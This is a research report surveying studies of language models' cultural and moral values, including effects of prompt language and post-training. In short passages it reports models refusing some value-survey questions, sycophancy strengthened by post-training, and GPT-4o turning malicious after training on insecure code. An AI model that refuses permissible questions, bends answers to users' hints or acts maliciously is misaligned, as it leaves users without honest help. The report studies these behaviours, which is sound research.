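The experiments suggest that later training easily changes a model's stance on a single topic but has less effect on its categories and broad leanings. The formula helps explain the difference. Most models already give some probability to both supporting and opposing immigration, so a modest reward can change which one they favour. A leaning towards love over freedom, however, can affect career advice, wedding speeches and the endings of stories, and ordinary preference data is unlikely to reward one side consistently in all of them.

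Moral categories such as fairness are probably harder still to remove. A model trained to oppose immigration needs some idea of fairness to argue that newcomers get more than their share, and needs the same idea if someone later trains it to argue the opposite. The moral distinctions that researchers found in base models remained after post-training, though sometimes in a very different form.

However, the evidence for this pattern comes from two kinds of comparison. Bhatia and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, whereas Christian and colleagues mostly compared two different models after the same training. If that training shifted the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models in the same direction, both could have changed a great deal and still kept much of the difference between them.

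The experiments on stances also often trained models directly on the opinions they measured, whereas nobody designed the preference data to make Llama care less about freedom. A fairer test would target values and stances with the same amount of training. Researchers could write 9,000 pairs of answers that differ only in whether they favour independence or relationships, then see whether training on them shifted a model's leaning between the two as quickly as views on immigration shifted.

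Later training can change some of a model's broad tendencies. Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with code, perhaps because changing a model's character changes many values together.

Sycophancy is another exception. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never change their answers to follow a hint in the prompt, such as an answer the user suggests. An internal direction linked to this behaviour is faint in base models, and post-training makes it three to five times stronger. Only the Qwen base model followed such hints. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so it may have picked up a habit that those assistants learned in post-training.

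## Whether a model's values change with the language of the prompt

If each language carried its own values, an assistant asked for the same advice in English and in Chinese should give answers that differ in a consistent way, as an American friend's and a Chinese friend's might. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) calls this idea a computational parallel to the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, also known as linguistic relativity. Researchers can test the idea easily because they only have to translate the question.

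### Overlapping circles and insurance slogans

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, the same psychological tests in English and in Chinese. The tests cover two differences that psychologists have reported between Americans and Chinese people. One is whether people put their own goals first (an independent orientation) or their ties to others (an interdependent one). The other is whether they think analytically, relying on formal logic and explaining behaviour by character, or holistically, paying more attention to context.

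In the tests of orientation, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" (MIT Sloan, *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*). They also chose a pair of circles to represent a person's relationship with family or colleagues, with options ranging from separate to almost completely overlapping. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes the thinking tests. In one, the models judged the argument that everything made of plants is healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, and therefore cigarettes are healthy. In another, they estimated the chance that two kindergarteners who fight will become lovers as adults.

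Both models were more interdependent and more holistic in Chinese. They chose circles with more overlap, blamed people's situations more and their personalities less, rejected the valid but absurd argument more often, and expected more change. Lu and Zhang told PsyPost that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. GPT's advice also changed with the language. It leaned towards an insurance slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your peace of mind" in English.

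The researchers ran each test 100 times in each language. This shows quite precisely how the two models answer those items, but not how they would answer other items about the same thing.

Lu and colleagues also told the models, in English, to answer as an average person born and living in China. The models' English answers then closely resembled their Chinese ones. So the models can express these attitudes in English too, which counts against the idea that the attitudes belong to the Chinese language itself.

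### Eight models and new items

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, argue that the original result depends on the particular models and tasks used. They tested eight newer models, including later versions of GPT and ERNIE, on more items.

| Test | Items in the original | Items in the new test | Models affected by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social orientation | 21 | 60 | DeepSeek, Qwen |
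| Causes of behaviour | 12 | 30 | ERNIE, GPT, Qwen |
| Logic | 4 | 30 | None |
| Expected change | 4 | 30 | Kimi, GPT |

The language of the prompt had no overall effect in any of the four experiments. In an extra test with the original circles, only ERNIE's choices changed with the language. Sun and Wang conclude that prompt language does not reliably influence a model's cultural orientation.

Some models seem to respond to the language of the prompt on some tests, but without a pattern that holds across models, so "not reliable" is a fair description of the effect. Of the 32 combinations of model and test in the table, seven showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce one or two at the usual threshold.

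Sun and Wang's replication was also inexact. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones from the same psychological scales. They asked the models to justify every rating, which may have made the answers more careful and more alike. In the test about causes of behaviour, they told the models in both languages to answer as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that a very similar instruction makes English answers look like Chinese ones, so Sun and Wang's instruction should shrink the difference the test was meant to detect.

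Sun and Wang sent their criticism to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study. By their account, the journal replied that the criticism did not "fundamentally challenge or criticize its conclusions to the extent we look for". This reply is defensible if the study's conclusions concern only GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, since nobody has shown that those two models answered differently from what Lu and colleagues reported. But the new tests make the finding look much weaker as a claim about language models in general.

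### Crossing the model's origin with the language

A Chinese company's model might have Chinese values whatever the language of the prompt. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a model's country of origin from the effect of the prompt's language by testing American and Chinese models in both English and Chinese. They used GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 and an image generator from each country, and collected 100 responses to each of eight tasks for each combination of country and language. In one task, the image generators drew a landscape, because East Asians tend to include more objects and draw a higher horizon than North Americans do.

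The researchers compared the results with known human differences on 18 measures. Answers in the two languages differed as people do on eight measures, contradicted the human pattern on seven and showed no difference on three. When the researchers compared models by country of origin, the answers matched the human pattern on seven measures, contradicted it on nine and showed no difference on two. Matches and contradictions were about equally common, as one would expect if the differences had little to do with human culture. The models listed more objects in a scene when the prompt was in English, whereas among people, East Asians mention more of the background.

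One result does support Lu and colleagues, though it comes from a single story about one company. In the story, a coworker kept arriving late, and the models' answers differed by language as people's do, both in how much blame they placed on the individual and in how much they placed on collective causes.

Hu and colleagues found that answers to the emotion tasks often sounded like the same relentlessly positive, helpful assistant. They attribute this to training on human preferences. If post-training selects one character and the model plays it in every language, changing the language of the prompt would be less likely to bring out a different one.

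Two other studies also found that the prompt's language did not produce a general lean. *Clash of Languages* (2026) covers 14 political topics in 16 languages. The two languages that differed most on one topic differed less, or in the opposite direction, on others. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) reports tests of six image generators on 960 scenarios. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese did not reverse any generator's leaning on any of six cultural dimensions, though the leanings may have changed in strength. For example, the images showed parents and children working together closely on the rules of the home in both languages.

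### What else changes with the language

Even where a model's answers differ between languages, the reason may be that translation changed the question, rather than that the model's values changed. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compares how seven models rate humans and AI systems. In English, the models rated humans as more emotionally perceptive than AI systems, but in Chinese they rated the two almost equally. The Chinese phrase used for this quality, *shan jie ren yi*, emphasises being considerate of others, so the models may have been rating a different quality.

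A Whorfian could reply that a language without an exact word for perceptiveness makes its speakers think about consideration instead. That would be a difference in which concept a word brings to mind. Researchers could test whether the model also values perceptiveness less in Chinese by describing the trait in a full sentence instead of naming it.

The measure can also depend on the language. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) classifies descriptions of pictures as holistic or analytic, and its classifications shifted by an average of 13.21% when the researchers translated the descriptions. The content was supposedly the same, so some of the apparent difference in thinking probably came from word order. The subject of the picture had a larger effect. When GPT-4o described pictures from Japanese culture in Japanese, 73% of the descriptions were holistic, 47 percentage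 points more than for a standard collection of photographs.

Models may treat the language of a prompt as a clue to where the user lives. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts that named no country, on topics such as unemployment insurance and freedom of expression. When the models had to give a single answer, they assumed American rules in 74.5% of the English responses and Chinese rules in 53.3% of the Chinese ones. All seven models, from both American and Chinese developers, showed this tendency.

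These prompts were about law, but the same assumption could easily affect personal advice. Suppose a woman asks in Chinese whether to take a job abroad while her father is ill. A model that assumes she lives in Chengdu may also assume that her relatives expect her to stay and that nobody else will sit with him in hospital. It could then give different advice than it would in English, even if it ranks career and family the same way in both languages. Similar assumptions may partly explain why commercial models praise China's government more in Chinese.

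Researchers could separate these explanations by stating the user's circumstances in the prompt. If a user who says she is in Toronto gets the same advice in Chinese and English, the model was using the language to guess her circumstances. If the advice still differs, the language has some influence of its own. Naming a nationality tests something slightly different, because it also encourages the model to imitate a typical member of that nation. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares such role instructions with answers in 12 languages, and finds that the two affect interpersonal advice differently and that the effects vary substantially between models.

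### Different verdicts, similar reasoning

Moral dilemmas test values more directly than circles and slogans do. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish whether actions were permissible. They used two English sets of dilemmas, one Chinese set, and UniMoral, which includes verdicts from speakers of each language.

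The models' verdicts differed considerably between languages, but they didn't move towards those of each language's speakers. On UniMoral, where 1 would be perfect agreement with the human majority, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. A model that adopted Hindi speakers' values in Hindi should agree with them about as well as it agrees with English speakers in English. On the Chinese dilemmas, the models did best in Russian. Some of the divergence is probably error, since models usually have much less Hindi than English to learn from.

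The researchers then used another model to sort the explanations given by one of the best models, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, into ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarian reasoning, which weighs an action's consequences for everyone, was the most common in five languages. In Hindi, the model appealed more often to duty. The explanations went through broadly similar stages in every language, such as identifying the problem and then applying a principle.

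Farid and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt's language alters a model's verdicts without making it adopt a local morality. The convergence across languages may partly reflect the instruction to reason step by step, since listing consequences is an easy way to do that, whatever the model's priorities are. An expert checked only 40 of the explanations, all in English or Hindi.

They also searched the training data of another model, OLMo 2, for phrases from its answers. Only about 3% of the English text matched the training data word for word, so the model was not just copying moral arguments. Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer (97% for English and 89% for Chinese), which they take as a sign that similar moral reasoning can come from quite different texts. But a search for exact Chinese phrases will nearly always find Chinese pages, so the model could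 still have learned the underlying idea from English and expressed it in Chinese.

### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often reasoned in English whatever language the prompt was in. An experiment that changes only the prompt's language may therefore leave much of the reasoning unchanged.

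Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the two separately. They collected 847 stories from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and adapted 1,048 Chinese dilemmas from CMoralEval to the same form. Nine models judged each story in all four combinations of English and Chinese. If $Y(s,t)$ is the percentage of stories in which a model blames the narrator, with the story in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $t$, then

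$$\text{effect of reasoning language} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(E,C) - Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) - Y(C,E)|\big)$$

where $E$ is English and $C$ is Chinese. The effect of the story's language is the same calculation with the story's language changed and the reasoning language held fixed.

Changing the reasoning language shifted the percentage by 7.2 points on average for the Reddit stories, and changing the story's language shifted it by 3.5. For the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3. So the reasoning language seems to matter about twice as much as the story's language. The effects varied widely between models. Each change shifted Claude's percentage by less than 3 points, while changing the reasoning language shifted ERNIE's by more than 20.

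The two-to-one ratio applies only to the overall percentage. In most models, changing the reasoning language and changing the story's language reversed roughly equal numbers of individual verdicts on the Reddit stories. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language often reversed more. These findings are compatible because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the overall percentage. If a change turns ten verdicts in a hundred from blame to acquittal and eight the other way, it reverses 18 verdicts but moves the percentage by only two points. The reasoning language seems to push verdicts more consistently in one direction, while the story's language may mostly affect close calls.

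When both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, most models were more lenient than when both were in English. To see whether their priorities had also changed, the researchers had five models rate how prominent each moral concern was in each story, and took the median. Three of the five were also among the nine judges, so the ratings and the verdicts may share some biases. The researchers then fitted

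$$\log\frac{P(\text{blame})}{1-P(\text{blame})} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d\, m_d$$

Here $m_d$ is the rating for concern $d$, such as care or loyalty, $\beta_d$ measures how much that concern affects the chance of blame, and $\beta_0$ is the model's general severity. In an invented example, if $\beta_0$ falls from −0.4 to −0.9, the chance of blame in a story where every rating is zero falls from 40% to 29%, although the concerns' relative importance is unchanged.

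The ranking of the concerns stayed very similar across the four conditions, with an average correlation of 0.88, but the severity of the judgments changed. Li and colleagues call this "calibration drift, not value drift". In this report's terms, the models kept their evaluative categories and most of their priorities but applied them less harshly. The change can still matter to a user. In English, one model condemned wealthy parents for demanding a paternity test before they would support their son's pregnant girlfriend, but in Chinese it sided with them.

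The researchers' own example shows the limits of this conclusion, because the model's answers appeal to equality in English and to loyalty in Chinese. An average over hundreds of stories can hide changes like this, and so can the list of concerns. The standard list merges the authority of institutions with family authority, which Li and colleagues connect to filial piety. They had to separate the two, and their equations then predicted the verdicts better.

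It is also unclear whether the language itself caused the leniency. To make a model reason in Chinese, the researchers used instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which come close to assigning it a Chinese persona. Telling the models to apply English moral standards while answering in Chinese reduced the leniency but didn't remove it. The Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Perhaps the models were more lenient in Chinese partly because they reasoned less about possible faults. People also give different moral answers in a foreign language without any change in their moral concepts, though it would be a stretch to say a model has a native language.

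### What languages share inside a model

Researchers have mostly found that language models contain a mixture of representations, some shared across languages and some separate. This suggests that although MIT Sloan describes GPT and ERNIE as processing Chinese prompts directly in Chinese, they may not be using an entirely separate set of Chinese concepts.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, looked for internal directions for seven concepts, including fairness and harmfulness, in 16 languages. They derived each direction from contrasting texts, such as requests for instructions to make breakfast and to make a bomb, then tested how often it ordered new pairs correctly, with 50% expected by chance. Accuracy was above 65% for even the smallest models in every language known to be in their training text, and above 81%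 in most of those languages for a model with seven billion weights.

The match between directions in different languages depended on the training text. In Llama 2, which was trained overwhelmingly on English, the English directions were relatively separate from the others. This is some evidence that an unequal mixture of languages produces less unified concepts. But the researchers had translated all their examples from English, so they could not have found concepts that exist in another language, such as Tamil, but have no English equivalent.

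*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) starts from 12 Chinese social values and tests models on 86,400 dilemma items in six languages. The models often made different choices when the same dilemma was presented in a different language. Yet the researchers could take a direction they had found for a value in one language and use it to steer the model's choices in another. So models can represent a value similarly across languages but weigh it differently in each.

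The share of features a model uses in common across languages varies widely between models. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) compared which features were active when five small models solved the same maths problems in six languages. In Gemma, 87% to 96% of the active features were the same in any two languages. In Llama the figure was 4% to 6%, and in Qwen it rose from around 13% in the earlier layers tested to more than half in the later ones. Swapping the values of shared features between languages usually disrupted the model less when the values came from the same problem than from a different one, so those features seem to carry some of the problem's content. Moral reasoning may be different, since an arithmetic problem has the same answer everywhere.

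Some features are specific to one language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched about two million features in a small Llama model and found 540 that were each active mainly in one of 15 languages. Most of these were in the middle and late layers, while features common to nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. This fits the idea that a model converts text into more general representations, works with them, and then turns the result back into a particular language.

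Andrylie and colleagues' examples concern form more than values. One English feature responds to the dates, numbers and punctuation of formal writing, and another to the fillers and hesitations of conversation. Strengthening such features can make the model switch languages. But the researchers counted only features active on more than 10% of a language's tokens. A feature for a particular Chinese idea of duty would be far too rare to qualify, so the search provides little evidence about whether models have moral concepts confined to one language. The strict criterion also helps explain why they found so few language-specific features in a Llama model when Bogdanov and Huang found so little sharing in a larger one.

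Social concepts may be more similar across languages than one might expect. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, used two multilingual models to compare the relations among 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. These relations were more consistent across languages for social and cultural concepts than for nature and motion. Training the models on many languages together could have made all the languages look more alike than they are, but that alone wouldn't explain why social concepts matched better. Within the social domain, languages spoken farther apart differed more.

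### What is left for a Whorfian

The language of the prompt, and especially of the reasoning, can probably change how severely a model judges and which considerations it mentions first. It seems to act mainly as a hint about the user and the kind of text to produce, rather than limiting what the model can think. The evidence fits poorly with a strong Whorfian reading, in which each language gives the model a separate conceptual scheme. A short instruction in English can produce supposedly Chinese attitudes, directions for values carry over between languages, and the order of a model's moral concerns stays much the same.

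Most of the detailed evidence comes from English and Chinese, which are both very common in training text. When prompted in Swahili, a model might rely more heavily on concepts it learned from English, or it might be less accurate. Either would look like a difference between languages, and only agreement with Swahili speakers' judgments would suggest that the model had learned their values.

These experiments also leave the model's training unchanged, so they can't measure how much of its values came from each language. Someone who grew up speaking Chinese with her parents and English at school might give the same advice in both languages because she has one set of values, drawn from both home and school. Similarly, a model that combines what it learned from Chinese novels and American advice columns could give answers that are consistent across languages but still depend heavily on both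 sources.

To isolate the effect of the pretraining text, developers would have to pretrain one model only on Chinese text and another only on English text, then give both the same post-training, translated into each model's language. If the two models still ranked filial duty differently when the prompt stated all the relevant facts, the pretraining text would be a likely cause. The difference could come from what Chinese writers say about parents or from the Chinese language itself, and a third model, pretrained on the Chinese texts translated into English, would help show which.

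## Aligning one model with many cultures

Most developers release one model to the whole world instead of pretraining a separate one for each culture. A woman in Lagos and a woman in Oslo may both ask the same model whether to take a job abroad while their fathers are ill. If neither mentions where she lives, the model has to rely on some default idea of what a daughter owes her father.

### Whose values a model uses by default

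Early models' default values were fairly clearly American. English made up over 93% of GPT-3's training data. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 texts from several countries and found that its output sometimes replaced the texts' values with ones more common in the United States.

Researchers now usually compare a model's answers with those of national populations. Many use the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about religion, politics and family for over 40 years. Answers to ten of its questions determine each country's position on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and trust in other people. Researchers can place a model on the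 same map by asking it those ten questions.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models in English. Two refused to answer some of the questions and could not be placed on the cultural map. The other ten, including four from Chinese companies, were all in the self-expression half. This agrees with an older result for five GPT models, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

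Other researchers use the six cultural dimensions of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave his 24-question survey to eight models, 50 times each. If $m_k$ is the average answer to question $k$, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of little importance), then

$$\text{individualism} = 35(m_{4} - m_{1}) + 35(m_{9} - m_{6}) + C$$

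The four questions cover aspects of an ideal job: security (question 4), time for personal life (question 1), respect from family and friends (question 9) and interesting work (question 6). A population therefore counts as individualist if it values personal time more than security, and interesting work more than a job that family and friends respect. The constant $C$ centres the scores on 50.

Luther and Brown compared each model's scores on six dimensions with those of six countries, adding up the differences for each country. When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States, including DeepSeek-V3.1 (52 points away), GPT-5 (87) and Claude Opus 4 (114). Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran. The two DeepSeek models differed from China, where their developer is based, by an average of more than 40 points per dimension.

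These distances are less reliable than they seem. The study compared models with only six countries, so a model that was actually closest to Australia might appear closest to the United States. Luther and Brown also set $C$ from the range of scores in their own data, so a model's distance from a country depends partly on which other models and prompts they tested. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), they ran a smaller version with a different set of models and slightly different wording. DeepSeek-V3's distance from the United States went from 97 points to 69, and DeepSeek-V3.1's went from 52 to 76. Both were still much closer to the United States than to China, so the general lean toward the United States is more reliable than any particular distance.

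*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice models give in 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as whether a host in Indonesia should open a present in front of the guest (usually not). When no country was named, advice from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models matched local norms 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the United States changed each model's hidden states less than naming any other country did, as one would expect if the models were already assuming something like the United States.

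### Ranked low or missing

A model can give advice that suits a culture poorly because it has one of the culture's categories but ranks it low, or because it lacks the category as people there use it.

Suppose the woman with the ill father says that she lives in Chengdu. The model accurately explains why her relatives might call it unfilial to leave, then advises her to put her own growth first. It has the concept of filial piety but gives it little weight. Giving the model more text about filial piety would probably change little, and a developer who wanted different advice would have to change that weight.

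In one dilemma in *C-VARC*, models disagreed about whether a child's preferences or the parents' authority should come first, although each option followed a recognised Chinese rule. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that people judge someone who breaks a law for a parent very differently from someone who breaks it for a stranger, while many models' judgments change less or inconsistently.

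Suppose the model has learned "filial piety" as another name for obeying one's parents. *Why China Succeeds* (2026) says that the Confucian classics treat filial piety as the root of benevolence towards everyone, and says that loyalty to a father ultimately gives way to righteousness. A model with the cruder category could not explain why a son who stops his father from cheating a neighbour might be acting filially. If a developer raised the priority of this category, the model's advice would get worse, because it would tell more people to obey their parents.

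A benchmark can encourage this mistake. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tests how safely models talk to children, has a rule for China that mentions *xiao* and penalises answers that coach a child to defy or directly confront parents. The rule may well protect children from a furious father. But a model could satisfy it by learning to avoid confrontation, without learning anything about affection or what parents owe their children in return.

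The best evidence that models lack a cultural category, or have it only in part, comes from *taarof*, the Iranian system of ritual politeness. When a taxi driver in Tehran says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 450 scenarios. Where *taarof* was expected, the models responded appropriately 34% to 42% of the time, compared with 82% for native Persian speakers and 42% for people with no Iranian background. A standard classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's answers as polite, but only 42% met Persian expectations. Putting more weight on politeness would therefore not have helped Llama 3 much, because its answers were already polite by another culture's rules.

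Even so, the models had learned something about *taarof*. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 37% to 69% when the researchers put the scenarios in Persian, and 12 worked examples raised Llama 3's from 37% to 58%. Some of the right answers were given for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o insisted on paying for a woman's dinner because men customarily pay, although *taarof* requires the same of anyone.

It is hard to tell from test scores alone whether a model lacks a category or fails to use it. When Arif and colleagues named the country, the models picked the local behaviour from two options 76% to 87% of the time, but recommended it in their own words only 58% to 75% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that models recognise norms they don't act on. But guessing could explain the whole difference, because a model that knew half the norms and guessed the rest would pick the right option 75% of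 the time.

### What the questionnaires leave out

A questionnaire can measure how a model ranks the categories its designers included, but a low score doesn't show whether another category is missing. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) lists the categories of four widely used frameworks, including Hofstede's dimensions and the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Filial piety is not among them, and the nearest categories, such as tradition, conformity and in-group collectivism, are much broader.

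The ten questions behind the cultural map cover topics such as God, abortion, national pride and signing petitions. A model could match China's position on the map exactly and still give a daughter advice about caring for her parents that her whole family found heartless. The full World Values Survey does ask whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, so part of the problem is which questions researchers select.

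Jeripity Venkata's comparison, which found models' advice more individualist than the populations it was for, appears to use the wrong survey questions. It labels question 31 "obedience" and uses it as the benchmark for the dilemma about an eldest child moving abroad, but that question asks whether men make better business executives than women. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same wave of the survey and groups question 31 with gender equality. Jeripity Venkata also uses a question about respect for authority for attitudes to divorce, and one about confidence in universities for women's careers.

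These mismatches undermine the results for individual countries, such as the large gap for Nigeria and the conclusion that models stereotype Japanese people as more collectivist than they are. The finding that the advice favors personal autonomy doesn't depend on the survey. One of the scoring models rated the advice about 4.6 out of 5 for promoting autonomy, whatever the dilemma.

Even a well-chosen category can combine things that people value separately. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, reports that critics thought the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire was too closely fitted to Western populations. Its successor splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match contributions. On the original, someone who cared a lot about one and not at all about the other might have looked moderately concerned about fairness.

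Researchers who want to add local categories must first find them. For a survey of Sri Lankan values, *LKValues* (2026) added 15 candidates that international questionnaires might miss. The researchers asked chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek to search the internet for them, a method that is unlikely to find a category missing from both the chatbots and the web. The standard categories may also fit models better than they fit people. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people and models wrote morals for stories, and the models' morals expressed one of Schwartz's values more often than people's did. But language models classified the morals, and they may classify sentences like their own more easily.

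Translation adds another difficulty. Australians call people who have risen too far above everyone else "tall poppies", and Johnson and colleagues point out that a literal translation doesn't convey the egalitarian attitude behind the term. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that "family obligation" has connotations in Hindi that machine translation may lose. *Same Values, Different Languages?* tried to match 12 Chinese social values to Schwartz's and found no direct counterpart for prosperity, which in the Chinese list means the nation's economic and military strength. A translated question about prosperity could easily become a question about personal wealth.

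The answers themselves are also unstable. Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question with different random seeds and in 30 differently worded prompts, and calculated

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

For 42% of the combinations of model and question, the model's answer varied more between seeds and prompts than the average answers of different models varied from one another. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings.

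This is consistent with the finding that models lean Western. The ratio compares models with each other, not with countries, so it would be high even if every model gave firmly Western answers with small variations. But claims that one model is more Chinese or more American than another need much better evidence. Refusals make that evidence harder to get, because the two models that could not be placed had declined questions about homosexuality, abortion and national pride, on which cultures differ widely.

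### Naming a culture in the prompt

The easiest remedy is cultural prompting, which means telling the model which country to answer for. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports that this brought later GPT models closer to the local population for 71% to 81% of countries, but did not entirely remove the Western default. Luther and Brown tested eight models, and seven moved closer overall to the countries they were asked to answer for. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell by 24%, while Llama 3.1 moved further away from five of the six countries. Even when asked to answer for France, all eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France.

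The wording of a request also affects how closely a model's answers match those of a local population. Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 survey questions to four models in four ways, for 13 combinations of language and country. For each way of asking, they measured how much closer the model's answers were to the local population's than its ordinary English answers were, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance.

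| Request | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Egypt" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from Egypt | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how an Egyptian would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Three of the models did best when asked to predict a population's answers. They evidently have information about other populations that they use less when answering as themselves or in a role. But GPT-5.4's predictions closed only about a fifth of the original gap. Even a perfect prediction would leave some of the gap, because a single answer can't match the range of answers a population gives. The gains were largest on religion and small or negative on trust in institutions, so the models seem to have learned the best-known differences between countries better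 than the subtler ones.

Naming a country can change a model's priorities and prompt it to use a category it already has, but it can't supply a category the model never learned. Describing the local norm can supply the missing category, at least for one conversation. When Arif and colleagues gave their models both the country and the true norm, 93% to 96% of the advice fitted local practice.

The same openness also lets false claims mislead the models. When the researchers stated the opposite of the true norm, for example that people in Thailand generally criticise each other directly, only 16% to 43% of the advice was right. The models often still had the right information. When the researchers blocked the false statement's influence on the answer inside Llama and Gemma, the advice became about as accurate as it was with no stated norm. Fine-tuning on examples with false norms raised accuracy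 on such prompts to between 85% and 93%, even for countries not in the training data.

### Local training and regional models

Training can have a more lasting effect than a prompt. Gohari Sadr and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 532 examples of appropriate and inappropriate responses to *taarof* scenarios. On new scenarios that called for *taarof*, its score rose from 37% to 59% with supervised fine-tuning and to 79% with preference optimisation, close to the level of native speakers. After preference optimisation, the model also did slightly better in situations where *taarof* is out of place, getting 19 of 27 right compared with 17 before, so it had not merely learned to refuse every offer. The new scenarios drew on the same set of customs as the training, so it is unclear how far the model would extend the idea to a custom it hadn't seen. But the results suggest that a fairly small number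 of examples can teach a model the rest of a concept it has only partly learned.

Text in the right language is not enough by itself. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 that its developers fine-tuned on Persian text, scored 41% where *taarof* was expected, slightly below the original. Persian articles about football or chemistry rarely show *taarof*, such as a taxi driver turning down payment. Conversations about everyday problems may be more useful. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated people in ten East and Southeast Asian regions asking for help, such as a Singaporean woman fitting her mother's funeral rites around her night shifts. Models fine-tuned on 27,860 of these dialogues gave better help and scored higher on other cultural tests. However, language models wrote the dialogues, using Wikipedia and a list of 962 taboo entries, so a category missing from the models,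 Wikipedia and the list would probably be missing from the training too.

Regional models have done surprisingly badly in survey comparisons. When asked to predict local answers, the Arabic model Jais gave answers slightly further from those of Arabic-speaking respondents, while all four general models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested moved closer. The Hindi model Airavata improved by 0.031, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4. These regional models are small, and a larger model may be better at predicting survey answers in general, so the comparison isn't a fair test of regional training. Pretraining on a lot of local writing still seems the most likely way to add a category that is rare elsewhere, because the category would appear in novels, quarrels and obituaries as well as in definitions. It is also the most expensive remedy, and these comparisons don't test it in a model as capable as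 GPT-5.4.

### A shared core and several outlooks

Developers might prefer one model that can represent several outlooks. The internal directions for Chinese social values in *Same Values, Different Languages?* offer a way to do this without retraining. Adding them to the hidden states of four models raised the models' agreement with the values by about 6 points on average, and by 20 points for Mistral in Chinese. A developer could store directions for many outlooks and switch between them. But such a direction strengthens a distinction the model already makes, so it can change the model's priorities more easily than it can give the model a new category.

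Another approach is to look for what cultures have in common. *MAVEN* (2026) cites evidence that Schwartz's ten values hold across cultures, and treats human rights declarations as statements of universal entitlements. A shared core is useful in practice because a company needs some rules that apply everywhere. For example, a model shouldn't help a family force their daughter to marry, even if their neighbours approve. It would also be strange if a user could change the model's view of torture by naming a different country.

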